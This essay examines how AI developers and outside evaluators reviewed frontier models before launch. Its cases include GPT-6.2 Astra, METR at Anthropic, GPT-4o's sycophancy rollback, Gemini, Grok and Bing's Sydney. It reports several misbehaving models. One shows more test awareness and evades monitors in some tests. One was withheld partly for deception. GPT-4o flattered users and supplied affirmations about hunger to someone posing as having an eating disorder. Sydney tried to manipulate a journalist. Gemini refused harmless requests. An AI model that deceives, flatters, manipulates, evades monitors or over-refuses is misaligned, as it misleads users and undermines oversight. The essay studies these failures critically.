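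| Awareness of being tested | More signs than in GPT-6 Astra |
| Ease of monitoring | Better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests |

OpenAI designed many of the biology tests itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Because the results were private, the model could not have read the answers during training. Baylor and colleagues had warned about that kind of leak in ordinary machine learning. An outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model could complete alone, and AISI tested the model's alignment.

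SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, published its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* on 2 December 2026. The report gives an unusually clear account of what an outside evaluator can change, and sets out SecureBio's timetable.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access to the model |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI its preliminary findings |
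| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions intended for launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio tested several versions, including one without any biological safeguards. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the model scored about 61 per cent, against 21.6 per cent for human experts. In another test, the model was asked to help get a dangerous DNA order past DNA manufacturers' screening. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and runs separate classifiers that block the exchange.

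The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in this test with the classifiers on, but only 2.1 per cent with them off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request even with the classifiers off. Testing only the finished product would have missed that the whole defence depended on one layer that an attacker might bypass. Xu and colleagues had worried about the same kind of dependence in 2020, when they trained chatbots to behave safely without a filter. After SecureBio's preliminary report, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

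The testers improved the product and, as far as the dates show, did not delay it. They had 22 days between first access and release, but only a week with the launch versions before their final report. They had no vote on the launch, which was the company leadership's decision under OpenAI's framework.

Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with admitting the High rating for self-improvement, but doubted that its precautions would be enough "if it mattered most". He also argued that similar alignment scores are a bad sign when models are becoming more aware of tests, because the scores are then weaker evidence of behaviour in real use. Less than two months after withholding one model partly for deception, OpenAI released another that was less forthcoming about obstacles than its September flagship. GPT-6.1 Astra may still have been far worse, but comparing the two would require both models' scores on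 the same tests.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have begun to examine companies as well as models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In 2020, Raji and colleagues had argued for internal audits partly because outsiders could usually test only a finished product. That limit no longer applies where a company chooses to give outsiders internal access.

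METR went further at Anthropic, where it wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, since a developer whose models improve faster has less time to test each one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Google, by contrast, had paid BSR for its assessment of the celebrity recognition tool.

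METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

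Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid releasing information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. This is a fairly good arrangement for a voluntary review, but much weaker than the investigation of Uber's fatal crash, in which a federal agency could publish its findings without the company's permission.

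The review was most useful as a check on Anthropic's own reports, in which the company argues that the risks from its models are low. In May 2026, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

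"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but it gives a different impression from "about 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could say so publicly, but it could not hold back a model or make the company declare the threshold met.

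## What frontier-model developers dropped or had to relearn

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The update had gone through more kinds of review than most products of the 2010s. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explains how the update got through those reviews. It gives far more detail than Microsoft ever gave about Tay.

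### The update that users liked

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version of its GPT-4o model told people what they wanted to hear. It praised them, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, which it supplied.

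OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Sculley and colleagues had warned of such interactions ten years earlier. OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, so the interaction alone does not explain why the reviewers let the fault through.

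| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model came across to experienced staff | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No failure reported |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

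The A/B test was poorly suited to exposing the fault because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. Someone who wants to hear that a bad plan is brilliant will probably approve of an answer that says so. Breaking the results down by user group would not necessarily help, since the people harmed may be among the most satisfied. YouTube had the same problem with watch time, and Facebook's live experiments had a similar one when they counted angry comments as engagement.

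Microsoft's developers had prepared Tay mainly for people who wanted a pleasant conversation, and hostile users exploited it. OpenAI's launch-blocking safety tests had the opposite gap, because they concentrated on malicious users while the sycophantic model could harm people who sincerely asked it for advice.

The expert testers raised concerns about changes in the model's tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but it had not made sycophancy a test that new models must pass. OpenAI weighed the testers' vague doubts against good numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

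The testers' doubts probably seem more significant now than they did then. OpenAI did not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose they are uneasy about 10 of 50 updates, including the only two that turn out badly. Holding back all ten would stop both bad updates and delay eight good ones. For a change to a chatbot's personality, such a delay does fairly little harm, because people can keep using the old version while staff investigate.

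### Withdrawal and a new rule

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback worked, but the rollout had left little time to notice a problem. Holding the update at 5 per cent of users for a week would have exposed about 25 million people instead of hundreds of millions. The delay would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had read what people wrote as well as counting their ratings, because the ratings from the small test had been good.

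OpenAI then changed its launch review. It had used its tests for hallucination (made-up answers) and deception mostly to track progress, and their results did not directly block a launch. It now promised to treat these faults, along with poor reliability and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

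OpenAI's new rule goes further than most firms' reforms in the 2010s. In 2020 Facebook would not launch a News Feed fix that materially reduced its engagement measure, whereas OpenAI promised to hold back changes with certain faults even if users liked them. The rule is also a possible basis for OpenAI's later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, since deception is one of the faults that can block a launch.

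### Gemini's pictures of people

Google Photos failed on Black people in 2015, and in February 2024 another Google product failed after the company tried to correct for that kind of bias. Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard, had been able to generate pictures of people for three weeks. MobileSyrup reported that it drew a racially diverse group when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and that it added people who were not white to pictures of America's Founding Fathers. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Google stopped the chatbot from drawing people.

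Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnic group. The tuning did not account for requests where showing a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

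Neither problem was new. Twitter's researchers had concluded that equal rates were not enough to make a photo crop acceptable, and Facebook's retrained filter had flagged more harmless comments.

Google could have looked for both faults by breaking down its test results by type of request as well as by the people pictured. Suppose 95 per cent of requests are general, such as "a doctor", and 5 per cent name a particular group or historical setting. If tuning raises the share of good answers from 60 to 90 per cent for general requests but cuts it from 95 to 50 per cent for specific ones, the overall score still rises from about 62 to 88 per cent. A team that checks only the overall score would see a large improvement and miss the serious failure on specific requests.

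Raghavan did not describe the tests Google had run before launch. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its testers had left out historical requests, or had tried them, objected to the results and been overruled. Google promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it. Its immediate response, disabling the feature, resembled its block on the word "gorilla" in Google Photos, but Google intended this one to be temporary.

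### Grok's instructions

Nine years after Tay, Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the same social network, by then renamed X. Grok answers people's posts in public. After an update in July 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reported that it also suggested people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. X deleted some of the posts several hours later.

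xAI apologised and blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Willison (2025) quotes the part of its statement that identifies three passages. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who were politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok reinforced whatever views the user had already expressed, including hate speech earlier in the thread.

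Tay had reportedly repeated users' words because of a feature its developers built, and xAI had instructed Grok to copy users' tone. An extremist could therefore supply material that either chatbot would publish under its own name. Microsoft's testers would have had to discover Tay's weakness by experiment, but anyone at xAI who could read Grok's instructions could have asked what would happen in a thread full of abuse.

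xAI found the passages by ablation, which means removing parts of a system and comparing the results. It could have made much the same comparison before launch, with a set of hostile threads as the test. The episode also shows how little a developer has to change to alter a product's behaviour. Google's old launch process, which covered new code, might have let three sentences of English through without review.

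### A test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board is older than ChatGPT. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, later said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in June 2024. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

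Microsoft then reversed its denial. In August 2024, two members of the US Congress wrote to OpenAI and referred to Microsoft's admission that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety approval (Warren and Trahan, 2024). They asked OpenAI to list every case in which a product had bypassed its safety procedures, and to explain who could veto a release and who could overrule that veto.

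OpenAI's directors had also been poorly informed. *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, Windows Central's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that an independent director heard about the Indian test from an employee after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended the meeting without mentioning the test. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

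The test in India seems to have found a fault. Futurism reported that users were complaining on a Microsoft forum about the chatbot's behaviour by late November 2022, more than two months before its launch in the West. The following February the chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him, and tried to convince him that his marriage was unhappy. According to Semafor, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said that the company thoroughly assessed the technology before release.

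Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). That may be true, but people in India had apparently met similar behaviour in a limited public test. A canary release protects other users only if somebody reads the reports from it and can stop the next stage. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times, OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too quickly, but Microsoft went ahead.

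### A disputed exemption and tight deadlines

The joint board faced another challenge over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. In a message reported by Windows Central, Altman indicated that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model did not need the board's review. The company's lead counsel disputed that. In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about what seems to be the same episode. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth when he said the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the board.

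Murati gave this evidence in a lawsuit that Musk, who owns a competing AI company, brought against OpenAI, but she gave it under oath and it agrees with the lead counsel's position. If the board had required the lawyers to confirm exemptions in writing, Murati would not have had to rely on Altman's word.

A team can also complete a review without enough time to do it well. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a former employee quoted by Warren and Trahan described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet the shipping date. An OpenAI representative gave reporters a different account, published in the Sun Journal. The representative said the team had realised that time would be short, so it rehearsed its tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to the representative, OpenAI would launch an earlier,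 already tested version if the results were alarming.

The fallback was a good idea because reviewers under pressure find it easier to reject a model if the company can still launch something on the promised day. But it did not give testers more time to find faults. According to Storyboard18, the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people, that OpenAI had recently given testers only a few days to check new models.

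### Google's Bard

Google had kept its chatbot Meena private, but it moved much faster after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It announced Bard in February 2023, gave it first to "trusted testers" (Fortune, 2023), and opened it to the public in March.

That April, The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch of Bard because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, edited their assessment, and according to the newspaper, the new version left out their recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks, and that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it should go ahead. Google said it had limited the release because of these debates.

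Gennai's explanation matters more than the disputed edits. If calling a public chatbot an experiment means reviewers no longer decide whether it launches, a team can make their review merely advisory by calling its product an experiment. Amazon had also called its Alexa contest bots a test when customers were already talking to them.

### The people who did the reviews

Several firms broke up or reduced their review teams during the same years. In November 2022, a week after Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed almost all of its machine learning ethics team, which had run the larger test of the cropping model. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles. Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. In January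 2024, Wired reported that Google was splitting up the team that had run its principles reviews.

Microsoft continued reviewing products after it closed its ethics and society team. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, and the monthly number of sensitive-use reviews has more than tripled since 2021. But the closed team had worked directly with designers, at a stage when products are easy to change. Twitter lost more, because the researchers who could have repeated the cropping study on other products were gone.

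OpenAI made a similar change in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on the risks of very powerful models, left, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI dismantled the team and weeks later announced a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman, its chief executive (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). A chief executive who wants to launch a product is a poor choice to lead the committee that checks it. Altman left the committee that September.

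Former employees can warn the public about a weak review if their contracts allow it. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting about $1.7 million at risk, the NZ Herald reported. Interview studies had found that people who raised concerns feared for their careers, but probably few of them knew so exactly how much they could lose. After the press revealed the agreements, OpenAI dropped the clause, released former staff from it, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for concerns.

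In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones.

Sorting launches by risk is reasonable, and Google's launch engineers gave low-risk services a shorter checklist in the 2000s. But it relies on the product team's description of its own product. The Google speech team that was certain its system could not be biased would have answered "no" to a question about bias. An automated reviewer would need enough background information to include a question about dialects.

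### What only the public can find

Developers can fairly respond to some of these criticisms that older tests do not suit general-purpose models. An engineer can mark each of a face classifier's answers right or wrong, but ChatGPT could give many acceptable answers to someone who asks whether to leave a job, and the company often does not know which groups that person belongs to. Counting who appears in generated pictures is easier, but Gemini's pictures of soldiers show that the right mix of people depends on the request.

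The defence is weaker when a customer uses a general model for an old task. If a firm has a chatbot flag abusive comments, people can label the comments and calculate false positive rates for each group, as they did for Google's classifier. A developer can run such tests for common uses, though not for every possible one.

Companies also defend testing in public more broadly. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab", said Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, in February 2023. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) quotes the remark critically and argues that, ideally, products would stay in the lab until their makers had fully tested them and made them safe. Taken literally, this standard would rule out releasing any chatbot, because nobody can fully test a product with an unlimited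 range of uses. OpenAI's experience also partly supports Mehdi, because the fault in GPT-4o became clear only when large numbers of people used it.

But Mehdi's argument only justifies letting some people try an unfinished product, not releasing it to everyone at once. It also doesn't apply to faults that staff could have found in an afternoon, such as Gemini's answers to historical requests. The optional early trial that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update is a sensible compromise, because volunteers know they are using a test version and can explain what bothers them.
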